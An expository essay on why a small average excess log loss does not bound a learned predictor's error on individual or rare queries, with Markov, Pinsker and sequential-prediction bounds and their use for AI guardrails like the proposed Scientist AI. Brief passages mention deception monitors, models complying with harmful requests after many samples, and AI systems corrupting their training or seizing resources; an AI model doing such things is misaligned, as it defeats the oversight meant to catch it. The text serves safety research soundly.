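# Average excess loss and per-query error guarantees for learned predictors

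## What do a small average loss and a per-query guarantee each promise?

A learned predictor is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a question and returns a probability. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it does well on average over a large collection of examples. Developers also report its performance as an average, such as accuracy on a benchmark or mean loss over a sample. The person who consults the predictor, however, has one question. An *average guarantee* bounds the mean error over a population of questions, while a *per-query guarantee* bounds the error on every question, or on the one at hand.

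A medical test can be accurate on average but uninformative for some patients. Suppose a clinic runs a blood test on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom carry an inherited trait that distorts the marker in their blood. The test is right for 970 of the 980 other patients but only 10 of the 20 carriers, which is no better than a coin flip. Its overall accuracy is 98%, yet a carrier learns nothing from her result. She cannot tell this from the overall accuracy, which would be the same if the 20 errors were scattered at random over all the patients.

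Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give a similar example. A student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. If his question were a random draw from the benchmark's pool, and he knew nothing else about it, he could reasonably be 90% confident in the answer. But his question may be of a kind on which the model nearly always fails, and average correctness doesn't guarantee that this answer is right. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) makes the same distinction for trained models in general, which come with a guarantee on average over the data distribution but none for a specific point.

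### Scoring a single answer

A *query* x is one input to the predictor, including its context. In the clinic, a query might be "given this record, does this patient have the disease?" The record is part of x, so two patients with different records make two different queries. For each query, the target probability P is the best answer anyone could give with the information in x, and Q is the predictor's answer. The *query distribution* gives the probability that each query occurs. It is π during training and λ in deployment, and the two may differ.

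Most training procedures for probabilities compare Q with what happened using the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what turned out true. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero when the predictor gave the truth a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, place the log loss in a family of scores that grew out of weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier in 1950 wanted a rule that would keep forecasters from improving their scores by misreporting their probabilities. The log loss has this property because its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability.

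A patient's record might leave one yes/no query at even odds (P = 0.5), while the predictor answers Q = 0.001. The losses, in nats, are as follows.

| What turns out true | Loss of the answer 0.001 | Loss of the answer 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (half the time) | 6.908 | 0.693 |
| No (half the time) | 0.001 | 0.693 |
| Expected loss | 3.454 | 0.693 |

Even the best possible answer has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, because the outcome is uncertain and no predictor can help that. The *excess loss* L(x) is what remains after subtracting this floor: 3.454 − 0.693, or about 2.76 nats. For a yes/no query the general formula is

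L(x) = P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P.

The second row of the table shows the outcome "no", which happens half the time. The terrible answer then has a far lower loss than the correct one, 0.001 against 0.693. A single outcome therefore cannot show that an answer was bad. Only the expected loss can, and most queries with a rich context come up just once, so we can't estimate it by averaging over repeats.

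Excess loss also measures only predictive error, not the harm an error causes. If the true risk is 1% and the predictor answers 0.1%, the tenfold understatement has an excess loss of only 0.014 nats, about 1/200 of the loss in the even-odds example. The error may well matter more to a doctor or an insurer than a loss this small would indicate.

### Why training works on an average

The training objective is a mean over sampled pairs of query and outcome. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel give, the procedure draws n pairs, computes the loss of the predictor's answer on each, adds the losses up, divides by n, and looks for the parameters that make the result smallest. With many samples this mean approaches a weighted sum over all queries, in which each query's expected loss has the weight π(x). The sum splits into two parts:

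average log loss = average floor + Σ π(x) L(x).

The floor depends on the world and on how much information the queries contain, not on the predictor, so minimising the log loss is equivalent to minimising the last term, the average excess loss ε. A developer can measure the left-hand side. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that a large enough sample suffices to approximate a model's loss, though the samples can be prohibitively expensive. The excess is not directly observable because the best achievable loss is unknown, so a measured loss of 0.3 nats could come from a perfect predictor on hard questions or a mediocre one on easy questions.

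This guarantee covers only the average because the objective weights each query by how often π produces it. Reducing the loss by 0.01 nats on a query that makes up one training draw in a hundred lowers the objective as much as reducing it by a whole nat on a query that makes up one draw in ten thousand. A network of limited size, trained for a limited time, will have some error left, and that error raises the objective least when it falls on rare queries. Queries that π never produces have no weight.

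There are still good reasons to use an average, because it can be estimated from a sample, whereas nobody has a list of the correct probabilities for single queries to train on. Computer scientists make the same trade when they analyse algorithms. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) describes the average-case approach as a search for good performance with respect to one specific probability distribution, and finds it useful where the designer understands the inputs in detail. He warns that for some problems it encourages a solution that fits the distributional assumption too closely. For a trained predictor the distribution is π, so interpreting a value of ε requires knowing which π it refers to.

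### Four kinds of promise

Between a statement about the average and a statement about every query there is room for two others. In ascending order of what they offer to the person with one question, the four are:

1. **On average over queries.** The mean of L(x) under π is at most ε.
2. **For most queries.** A share of at least 1 − δ of queries, weighted by π, have L(x) ≤ t, where t is the largest excess loss that one is willing to tolerate and δ is a small fraction.
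3. **For each member of a named class.** L(x) ≤ t for every query in some stated set, such as all queries about carriers of the trait.
4. **For every query.** L(x) ≤ t whatever x is. The query distribution has dropped out of the statement.

When an answer can only be right or wrong, the first two promises, a small loss on average and a small loss on most inputs, coincide, because a mean accuracy of 98% means a right answer for 98% of patients. They differ once errors vary in size. Amit and colleagues define the second promise for this case by calling a model approximately correct if, with at least a stated probability over the inputs, its loss stays below a stated threshold. By Markov's inequality, a bound on the average loss always implies some promise of this kind. The reverse fails for log loss, because the loss on the exceptions can be arbitrarily large, so not every promise on the list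 implies the one before it. The weakness of a promise about most inputs is that the user doesn't know which inputs are the exceptions, so a promise that covers 98% of patients may leave out the 2% who carry the trait.

The third promise would help the carriers, provided that someone has specified them as a class. It is easy to confuse with a weaker promise about the average over the class. A clinic that reports 95% accuracy among carriers has ruled out the coin-flipping test, but the remaining errors could still be concentrated in a smaller group of carriers, such as children.

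A useless predictor can satisfy an error guarantee that holds for every query. A program that always answers 0.5 has an excess loss of at most 0.693 nats on every yes/no query, without any training or assumptions. Its excess loss is zero for a patient with even odds of having the disease and the full 0.693 nats for a patient who certainly has it. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on the tolerance t as well as on the range of queries it covers. Ideally, a predictor would meet a small t on every query and also give probabilities near 0 or 1 when the evidence is clear.

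### What an excess of exactly zero settles

If the average excess loss ε is exactly zero, the average guarantee also gives a per-query guarantee, because the average is a sum of nonnegative terms π(x) L(x) and is zero only if every term is zero. Then Q = P on every query with positive training weight. In this sense, a training objective with a *unique optimum* fixes all the answers at once. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem with the qualification "almost surely", which leaves out sets of queries with probability zero under the input distribution.

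The argument has a prominent use in the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate the probability of statements about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its target P is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior belief on a fixed body of data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires a training objective that is zero at this posterior and positive everywhere else, so a value of zero means agreement with the posterior on every query in the permitted family. If the objective is an average, each of those queries needs positive weight. Because the weights must sum to one and the family covers a vast range of natural-language questions, nearly all the weights must be tiny.

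Having a single correct probability for each query matters to the proposal. An earlier and longer account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), argues that if several answers to a query were equally correct, a hidden process inside the system could choose among them to influence events. A single correct probability removes that freedom, except for queries whose premises have probability zero. For those queries the conditional probability is undefined, so any answer would satisfy the objective.

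But real training stops at an average excess loss above zero, where the argument no longer determines the answer to any particular query. Suppose the average excess is ε = 0.0001 nats, which would be a remarkable achievement, and every target is 0.5. One predictor reaches this average by outputting about 0.493 for every query, an error hardly anyone would notice. Another outputs exactly 0.5 on almost all queries and 0.001 on a rare few, just often enough to bring the average up to ε. We can't tell these two predictors apart from ε alone, because it is the same for both.

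Neither paper on the Scientist AI claims that training would reduce the excess loss to zero. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues concedes that finite computing power leaves room for unexpected behaviour and that the network cannot give the most accurate answer to every possible query. It proposes confidence intervals and extra computation at run time as remedies. The 2026 paper treats the posterior as an ideal that the predictor approaches, with a remaining error set by the computing budget, and leaves the size of that error to future work.

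The gap matters because one intended use of the Scientist AI is as a *guardrail*. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI leads to harm, and the surrounding system would block the action if the estimate was too high. Each estimate is a single query. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.5 and the predictor outputs 0.001, the action passes a 1% threshold, however small the average excess loss over the training queries was. Bengio and colleagues call their accuracy guarantee distributional, and for safety they rely on a separate argument that training is unlikely to produce the many coordinated errors that a serious harm would require.

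## How many queries can be badly answered when the average excess loss is small?

Two predictors can share an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats although one is slightly wrong everywhere and the other is badly wrong on a rare few queries. The average does limit how common those few can be. Excess loss is never negative, so nothing can offset a large excess on some queries, and each of them uses up part of a fixed total. *Markov's inequality* turns this into a number: the share of queries with an excess loss of at least t is at most ε/t. To prove it, let p be that share, weighted by π. Then

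ε = Σ π(x) L(x) ≥ the same sum over only the queries with L(x) ≥ t

≥ t · p, and therefore p ≤ ε/t.

The first line leaves out the queries whose excess is below t, which cannot increase the sum because no term is negative. The second line replaces each remaining excess with t, its smallest possible value. The proof makes no assumption about the network, the training procedure or the shape of the loss distribution.

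The excess loss is 2.76 nats for the patient with even odds of disease who gets the answer 0.001. With ε = 0.0001, at most 0.0001/2.76 of all queries, or 0.0036%, can have an error this large. That is at most about 36,000 on average in a billion queries from π. The bound weakens as the tolerance t shrinks, and once t is no larger than ε, it rules nothing out because it allows a share of 100%.

### From excess loss to an error in the probability

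Someone who consults a predictor will usually want to know how far the stated probability is from the right one, not how many nats the error costs. *Pinsker's inequality* connects the two. For a yes/no query it reads

L(x) ≥ 2(P − Q)².

Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses a version for any number of outcomes, in which the absolute differences between the two distributions add up to at most √(2L). On a yes/no query, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are off by the same amount, so their sum is 2|P − Q|, and squaring both sides of the bound gives the formula above.

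Let δ now stand for the size of an error in the probability, rather than for a share of queries. If an answer is off by at least δ, its excess loss is at least 2δ². Markov's inequality with t = 2δ² then limits the share of such answers to

ε/(2δ²).

If the average excess loss ε is 0.0001, at most 0.0001/0.02, or 0.5%, of queries can have an error of δ = 0.1 or more. The bound is inversely proportional to δ², so it weakens quickly for smaller errors. Up to half of all queries could have errors of 0.01 or more, and at δ = 0.007 the bound reaches 100%. A predictor with this average excess loss can reach that bound by answering about 0.493 when every target is 0.5, which makes it off by about 0.007 on every query.

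Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for small errors around even odds, but it can be very loose when the target is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the predictor answers 0.1%. The error in the probability is only 0.009, and under the formula up to 62% of queries could have an error that large. The actual excess loss is 0.014 nats, and applying Markov's inequality to it directly lowers the limit to 0.7%. For a specific error, it is therefore better to compute the excess loss than to use δ.

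| Target and answer | Excess loss (nats) | Largest share at ε = 0.0001 | In a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 answered as 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.0036% | 36,000 |
| 0.1 answered as 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.069% | 690,000 |
| 0.5 answered as 0.4 | 0.0204 | 0.49% | 4.9 million |
| 0.01 answered as 0.001 | 0.0141 | 0.71% | 7.1 million |

Each row assumes that all of ε goes into one kind of error, so the rows are alternatives. Understating a small risk tenfold adds little excess loss, so an average bound allows about 200 times as many of these understatements as of the drastic error in the first row.

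### Any 36 queries in a million

No smaller bound on the share of bad queries can be proved from ε alone. If queries with total frequency ε/t each have an excess loss of exactly t, and all the others have zero, then the average is t · ε/t = ε and the share of bad queries equals the bound.

This construction doesn't restrict which queries go into the set. Suppose there are a million possible queries, all equally likely. A predictor with ε = 0.0001 can make the 2.76-nat error on 36 of them and be perfect on the rest. There are more than 10^174 ways to choose the 36, and all of them give the same average, so ε can't be used to tell which queries are answered badly. The 36 might be scattered at random, or they might make up a whole rare class, such as every query about one disease. A real network may not be able to produce most of these patterns, and how trained networks do spread their loss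 has to be measured.

The 0.0036% figure is thus a probability over the draw of the query and, like the algebra student's 90%, may not hold for the particular question a user asks. Theoretical work also shows that a model can match a normal model's average accuracy and still err on inputs that someone has chosen. In the 2026 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues accept this limit for their own predictor, writing that after any finite amount of training it may be overconfident on some improbable queries.

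### Bounds from higher moments

More information about the distribution of losses can shrink the share of bad queries. Suppose a developer knows the mean of L(x)² as well as the mean of L(x). An excess loss is at least t exactly when its square is at least t², so Markov's inequality applied to the squares gives

share of queries with L(x) ≥ t ≤ (mean of L²)/t².

The mean squared excess loss distinguishes the two predictors, even though both have the same average ε. If the excess is 0.0001 nats on every query, the mean square is 0.00000001. If the same average comes entirely from rare errors of 2.76 nats, the mean square is about 0.000276, more than 27,000 times as large. If the mean square is 0.00001, at most 0.00001/2.76² of queries can have an error of 2.76 nats. That is about 1,300 in a billion, instead of the 36,000 allowed by the average alone.

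Higher powers give similar bounds. For example, the share of queries with an excess of t or more is at most the mean of L³ divided by t³. Bounds that use exponentials, called Chernoff bounds, can be tighter still. If the mean of e^(10L) is at most 2, the share with an excess of 2.76 nats or more is at most 2e^(−27.6), or about two in a trillion.

These results still don't identify which queries are answered badly. A mean square of 0.00001 allows one bad query among the million equally likely ones, and it can be any of them. The bound rules out a bad answer to a particular query only when that query's frequency exceeds the permitted share of bad queries. For inputs as varied as natural-language questions with their context, any single query is far too rare for this to help.

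Higher moments are also hard to estimate. A developer who knew the average floor could estimate the mean excess loss from outcomes. This does not work for the mean square, because the realised loss on a query combines the predictor's error with the randomness of the outcome, and squaring does not separate them. Even if the excess on each query were visible, a sample could easily miss the values that matter most. If the bad queries have a total frequency of 0.0036%, a random test of 10,000 queries contains none of them about 70% of the time, and the estimated mean square would then be misleadingly low.

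### Decisions that rest on many answers

A decision may depend on many queries at once, as when a program asks about each step of a plan or compares many possible plans. The *union bound* covers this case: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a decision rests on m queries and each of them is a draw from π, the probability that at least one has an excess loss of t or more is at most

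m · ε/t.

For m = 1,000 and the 2.76-nat error, the bound is 3.6%. It grows in proportion to m and becomes vacuous at about 27,600 queries, where it reaches 100%. To keep the bound for a thousand-query decision at the single-query value of 0.0036%, the developer would need an average excess loss a thousand times smaller.

The union bound doesn't require the queries to be independent. If they are independent and the share of bad queries is as large as Markov's inequality allows, the exact probability of at least one bad answer in a thousand queries is also close to 3.6%, so the bound is nearly tight. The expected number of bad answers is at most 0.036 with or without independence, but dependence changes how the errors cluster. If all thousand queries are the same question, the chance of any error is only 0.0036%, but an error makes all thousand answers wrong. Taking a majority vote over the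 answers would therefore work well against independent errors but wouldn't help with repeated ones.

The 3.6% can matter more when a program uses the answers to choose a plan. Suppose a program queries a predictor for the risk of each of 1,000 plans and carries out the plan with the lowest answer. If the predictor gives 0.001 for a plan whose true risk is 0.5, and every accurate answer is higher, the program picks that plan. The chance that the chosen plan has a bad answer may be as high as 3.6%, compared with at most 0.0036% for a plan chosen at random.

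### An error budget over time

So far the average has been over separate queries from a fixed distribution. A predictor may instead process one long sequence, forecasting each new observation from all the earlier ones. Each query's context is then the whole past, so no query repeats. A classical result for this setting concerns the *Bayesian mixture*, which gives each hypothesis in a list a prior weight and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well.

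Hutter proves that if the true hypothesis is on the list with prior weight w, the mixture's total expected excess log loss is at most

ln(1/w),

however long the sequence runs. The derivation is short. The mixture assigns every sequence a probability that is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is w times the probability under the truth. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w times the true one. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of the truth by at most ln(1/w). The expectation of this difference is the sum of the expected excess losses at the individual steps, so that sum obeys the same limit.

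Suppose w = 2^−1000. The budget is then 1000 ln 2, or about 693 nats. Dividing by 2.76 gives at most 251 expected errors of the even-odds kind over all future predictions. After 6.9 million predictions, the budget implies an average excess of at most 0.0001 nats per prediction, which is the running example's ε, and 0.0036% of 6.9 million is again 251. Under the sequential result, the total also stops growing, so the average must keep falling.

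A weight of 2^−1000 arises naturally in Solomonoff induction, a theoretical scheme that mixes all computable hypotheses and gives each a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that, for a sequence without randomness, the gaps between 1 and the probability given to each actual next symbol add up to at most K ln 2. But a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, and a hypothesis that needs a megabyte of program would allow about two million of the 2.76-nat errors. If the true hypothesis isn't in the mixture, its weight is zero and the budget is infinite.

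The budget does not determine when the errors happen. Suppose a rival hypothesis has a larger prior weight than the true one and makes the same forecasts until some step T, which could be ten or ten million. The mixture still gives the rival more weight at T, so if the rival's forecast there is confidently wrong, the mixture's forecast will also be bad. According to the treatise, the gap at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, so the errors are rare in the long run, but this does not determine which steps have them.

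The logarithm in the bound also depends on averaging over the whole list of hypotheses. To save compute, a predictor might use only the most probable hypothesis at each step. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning by imitation, one of its authors explains that the error bound for this predictor grows with 1/w instead of ln(1/w). Up to 1/w hypotheses can have as much prior weight as the truth, and in the worst case each becomes the most probable in turn, makes one error and is ruled out. For w = 2^−1000, the worst case is about 10^301 errors. The author considers this far-fetched, since most wrong hypotheses would fail at the first few observations rather than one at a time. That judgement about which hypotheses are likely to be on the list does not follow from the bound.

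### Expectation and high probability

The figure of 251 errors is an expectation over all the sequences that the truth might generate, but a user sees only one of them. Even when the expected number of errors is small, a small fraction of runs can have many errors, just as a few queries can have large losses when the average loss is small. For example, a predictor that makes no errors in 99% of runs and 25,100 errors in the remaining 1% has an expected number of errors of 251.

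A true Bayesian mixture can't behave like this. Its log loss exceeds the truth's by at most 693 nats on every sequence, not only on average, and a run with 25,100 such errors would have an excess of around 69,000 nats, almost certainly breaking that limit. Predictors in general have no such limit, and *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) studies what can still be guaranteed for them. It considers losses that cannot exceed a fixed maximum and bounds the *regret*, which is the predictor's average loss per step minus that of the best possible predictor on the same sequence. Regret can be negative in a single run, because the worse predictor may get lucky. As Frey and colleagues point out in their conference slides, a small expected regret therefore does not guarantee a small regret in a given run. Because regret can be negative,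 Markov's inequality, which needs a non-negative quantity, also does not apply to it directly.

Their proof avoids this obstacle by first showing that, with high probability, the regret is below a fixed multiple of the average distance between the predictor's distribution and the true one along the sequence, plus a term that shrinks as the sequence grows. That distance is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it. When the proof starts from the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, the main term of the resulting bound contains a factor of 1/√η, where η is the failure probability.

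A guarantee that holds with 99% probability is much looser than a bound on the expected regret. If we spread the budget of 693 nats over 6.9 million steps and count an error whenever the predictor names the wrong next symbol, the expected regret is at most 0.7 extra errors per hundred steps. The 99% guarantee permits about 20 extra errors per hundred steps.

Frey and colleagues also prove that no general argument can replace the factor with one that grows significantly more slowly as η shrinks. In their counterexample, a prediction problem, the regret is zero in most runs and close to its maximum in a small share of them. The result covers arbitrary approximations to the truth, so it does not exclude a better bound in terms of w for mixtures. The paper leaves open which further assumptions would reduce the factor to a logarithm of 1/η. In 4,000 simulated runs on a simple random process with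 two states, the mean regret came close to zero as the sequences grew longer, and the regret in the unlucky runs did so noticeably later.

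## When does an average bound say nothing about a rare class of queries?

The 36 drastic errors that an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats allows in a million queries could all concern one disease. Whether the average protects patients with that disease depends on how often their queries come up. Let C be a *query class*, a set of queries with a common property, and let p be its frequency, the probability that a draw from π falls in C. The queries in C contribute only part of the total excess loss, and the other queries cannot contribute a negative amount, so

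ε ≥ Σ π(x) L(x) over the queries in C = p · (mean excess loss inside C).

Dividing by p gives

mean excess loss inside C ≤ ε/p.

Markov's inequality inside the class then limits the share of its queries with an excess loss of t or more to

ε/(tp).

A share cannot exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out once p is at or below ε/t. For the 2.76-nat error, where the predictor gives 0.001 for an event with a true probability of 0.5, ε/t is 0.0036%, or one query in 27,600.

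| Frequency of the class | Its queries in a billion | Mean excess inside it is at most | Share with the 2.76-nat error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | 0.001 nats | 0.036% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.1 nats | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 nat | 36% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 10 nats | 100% (vacuous) |

In the last row, the predictor can make the 2.76-nat error on every query in the class, because this adds only 0.00001 × 2.76 = 0.0000276 nats to the average, little more than a quarter of ε. The errors could be much worse. The bound allows a mean excess of 10 nats in this class, so the predictor could answer about one in two billion when the correct probability is one half. To limit drastic errors to 1% of this class, the developer would need an average excess loss about 360 times smaller than ε.

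An average bound can allow milder errors on every query in even a fairly common class. Understating a 1% risk tenfold has an excess loss of 0.0141 nats, which puts the threshold at 0.71%, so every risk in a class that makes up one query in 150 could be understated this way. In the clinic example, where carriers are 2% of patients, a blood test with an average excess of 0.0001 nats could make the drastic error for at most 0.18% of carriers, but the tenfold understatement for more than a third of them.

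### Why high-stakes queries tend to be rare

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe but would do enormous damage if it ever suggested building a doomsday device. It argues that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of such events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise attributes highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs to the averaging objective.

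Serious hazards are rare partly because people work to prevent them. If a reactor overheated every week, its operators would redesign it, so the logs of a working plant contain few cases of overheating. A predictor trained on those logs therefore has few examples of the queries on which the plant's safety depends.

Queries about a disease first described after training ended have a frequency of zero in π, so no value of ε limits the error on them. Other queries come up only once, such as a question about one patient's full record or about whether to go ahead with a particular plan. Each of these is a class of its own, and if its frequency is one in ten billion, the class bound allows an excess loss of a million nats.

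Capturing a feature that matters only in rare cases also does little to improve an averaged objective. The Alignment Research Center found this problem in its own proposal for estimating rare failures, which fits a simplified statistical model to a network's internal activity by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A feature that tracks lethality might help estimate the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so the fitted model could omit it.

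A trained network may still do well on a rare class. For example, one that has learned chemistry from common questions may answer an unusual one well. But expecting this requires evidence about how the network generalises, because ε is compatible with failure on the whole class. Classes that are rare in training also may not stay rare in use, since users may seek out the inputs on which a model fails.

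### Random tests miss the same classes

Suppose a predictor fails on a fraction r of queries from π, and a tester draws n queries at random. Each query passes with probability 1 − r, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

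3/n.

If a predictor passes 100,000 random tests without a failure, the bound on its average failure rate is 0.003%. It can meet that bound and still fail on every query in a class that makes up 0.001% of queries. On average, 100,000 random tests include one query from the class, and the probability that they include none is 0.99999^100,000, or 37%. It takes about 300,000 tests to bring that probability below 5%. Even a test that includes such a query may not reveal the failure, because a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong.

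Safety tests of language models often use far fewer than 100,000 queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that tested for misgrading and found no cases in 2,800 sampled outputs. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%. The paper also cites a larger test, in which OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts.

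Deployed systems answer far more queries than this. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, from more than 700 million weekly users. The volume has probably grown since, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests. The table shows how many failures could still occur each day after a clean test, at 2.5 billion queries a day, if test and deployment queries had the same distribution.

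| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.5 million |
| 2,800 | 0.11% | 2.7 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 75,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 2.5 |

Small tests can also leave it unclear whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer and colleagues examine a language model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand samples each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contain no failures, so the tester can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples in total to show that it did. The number of samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

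*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate small failure rates with fewer samples. The researchers sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful outputs are common, and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This *importance sampling* matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it estimates the failure rate on one query at a time, so it addresses rare outputs rather than rare queries. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one output for each, and to 74% when they took 10,000 for each.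 The researchers then apply extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to many such single-query estimates to predict the average and worst-case harm on untried queries.

Jones and colleagues based their earlier forecasts on the same theory. They estimated the probability of a harmful output for each test query, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and extended the curve to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries have the same distribution and that the most dangerous queries continue the pattern of the ten highest values. A sample of 900 has less than a 1% chance of including a query from a class of frequency 0.001%, so if the model behaves differently on that class, the fitted curve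 will usually not reflect it.

### Giving a class a fixed weight

A developer who can name an important class doesn't have to accept its natural frequency. Suppose a fixed share τ of the training queries comes from the class, the rest come from outside it, and ε is now the average excess loss on this new mixture. The derivation of the class bound still works with τ in place of p, so

mean excess loss inside the class ≤ ε/τ.

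With τ = 10% and ε = 0.0001, at most 0.036% of the class's queries can have the 2.76-nat error, even if the class makes up only one natural query in a billion. This is the guarantee in the first row of the first table. Bengio and colleagues also use a weight of this kind for safety queries in the Scientist AI proposal. The same weight helps in testing. If 10,000 of 100,000 test queries come from the class and none fails, the 95% upper bound on the class's failure rate is 0.03%.

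The other queries now have a total weight of 1 − τ, so their mean excess is at most ε/(1 − τ), or 0.00011 nats. This bound is only slightly looser than before, but the developer still has to reach an average of 0.0001 nats on the new mixture. That may be much harder if the class contains difficult queries that previously had almost no weight.

The extra weight must depend on the query, not on its outcome. Weighting a whole query more heavily leaves its target P unchanged. If a developer instead gave ten times the weight to training cases in which an accident happened, the predictor would learn to overstate the risk. For a query with a true accident risk of 1%, the answer that minimises the weighted loss is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9.2%, which is roughly nine times the true risk.

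Reweighting requires someone to name the class in advance and find enough queries from it, with outcomes to train on. A hazard that has never occurred may have no such outcomes. The weights must also sum to one. A developer who names 1,000 classes and gives each a weight of 0.1% can guarantee only that at most 3.6% of each class has the drastic error. With 27,600 equally weighted classes, the guarantee is vacuous again.

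Rare subclasses of a named class have the same problem. Suppose 10% of training queries concern hazards at chemical plants, and one in 5,000 of these is about a particular reaction. Queries about the reaction have a total weight of 0.002%, so the predictor can get all of them drastically wrong. The developer could give the reaction its own weight, but then the same could happen to queries about the reaction at unusually high pressure. If the developer kept dividing classes this way, they would end up with single queries, which are far too numerous for each to have a useful weight.

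Developers can also use a *red team*, people or programs that search for inputs on which a model fails, and train the model on those inputs. This can uncover classes that nobody thought to list. But the Alignment Research Center points out that users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources. The Center proposes treating the red team's procedure as a query distribution and estimating the probability that it produces a catastrophic input. That distribution can also have rare classes, and if failures are rare enough, billions of samples may not include a single failure.

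### Errors that can and cannot be undone

Whether high error on a rare class is tolerable depends on how much harm the errors do. Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* describes a setting in which an average guarantee is enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then train on the decisions that arise in use. When a new kind of query appears, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the errors do much harm.

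Christiano makes this precise with a bound on regret. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay, in decisions, before retraining can take account of new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total cost, relative to a system that pursues the intended aims throughout, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

The bound on the average cost per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Suppose a decision can cost at most $1, the delay is 1,000 decisions and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is $1 per decision, which is uninformative because no decision can cost more than that anyway. After ten billion, it is one cent. Standard training by gradient descent provably meets a bound of this form when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The losses of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects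 a similar bound for them on heuristic grounds.

The delay in correcting errors matters for a class of queries on which the predictor always fails. At 2.5 billion queries a day, a class that makes up 0.001% of them comes up 25,000 times. If developers take a week to notice and correct the failure, the predictor will have given about 175,000 bad answers. That may be acceptable if each one wastes a minute of somebody's time, but not if each leads to a wrong dose of medicine. The correction also comes too late for any question that is asked only once.

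Christiano isolates the low-stakes case as an easier subproblem and doesn't claim that it describes the real world. This case requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. Even then, he thinks conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

Christiano's earlier post *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that is unacceptable even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Alignment Research Center counts such an accident as undesirable but reserves the term for events like the destruction of all life on Earth. Under either definition, retraining after a catastrophe is too late to prevent the harm. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake,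 and the regret bound allows all of it to be lost.

In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler argues that advanced AI could put people in this position. A very intelligent system with almost any influence over the world could cause irrecoverable harm in a few actions if it tried. He concludes that developers probably need to train a system that is right every time, or almost every time.

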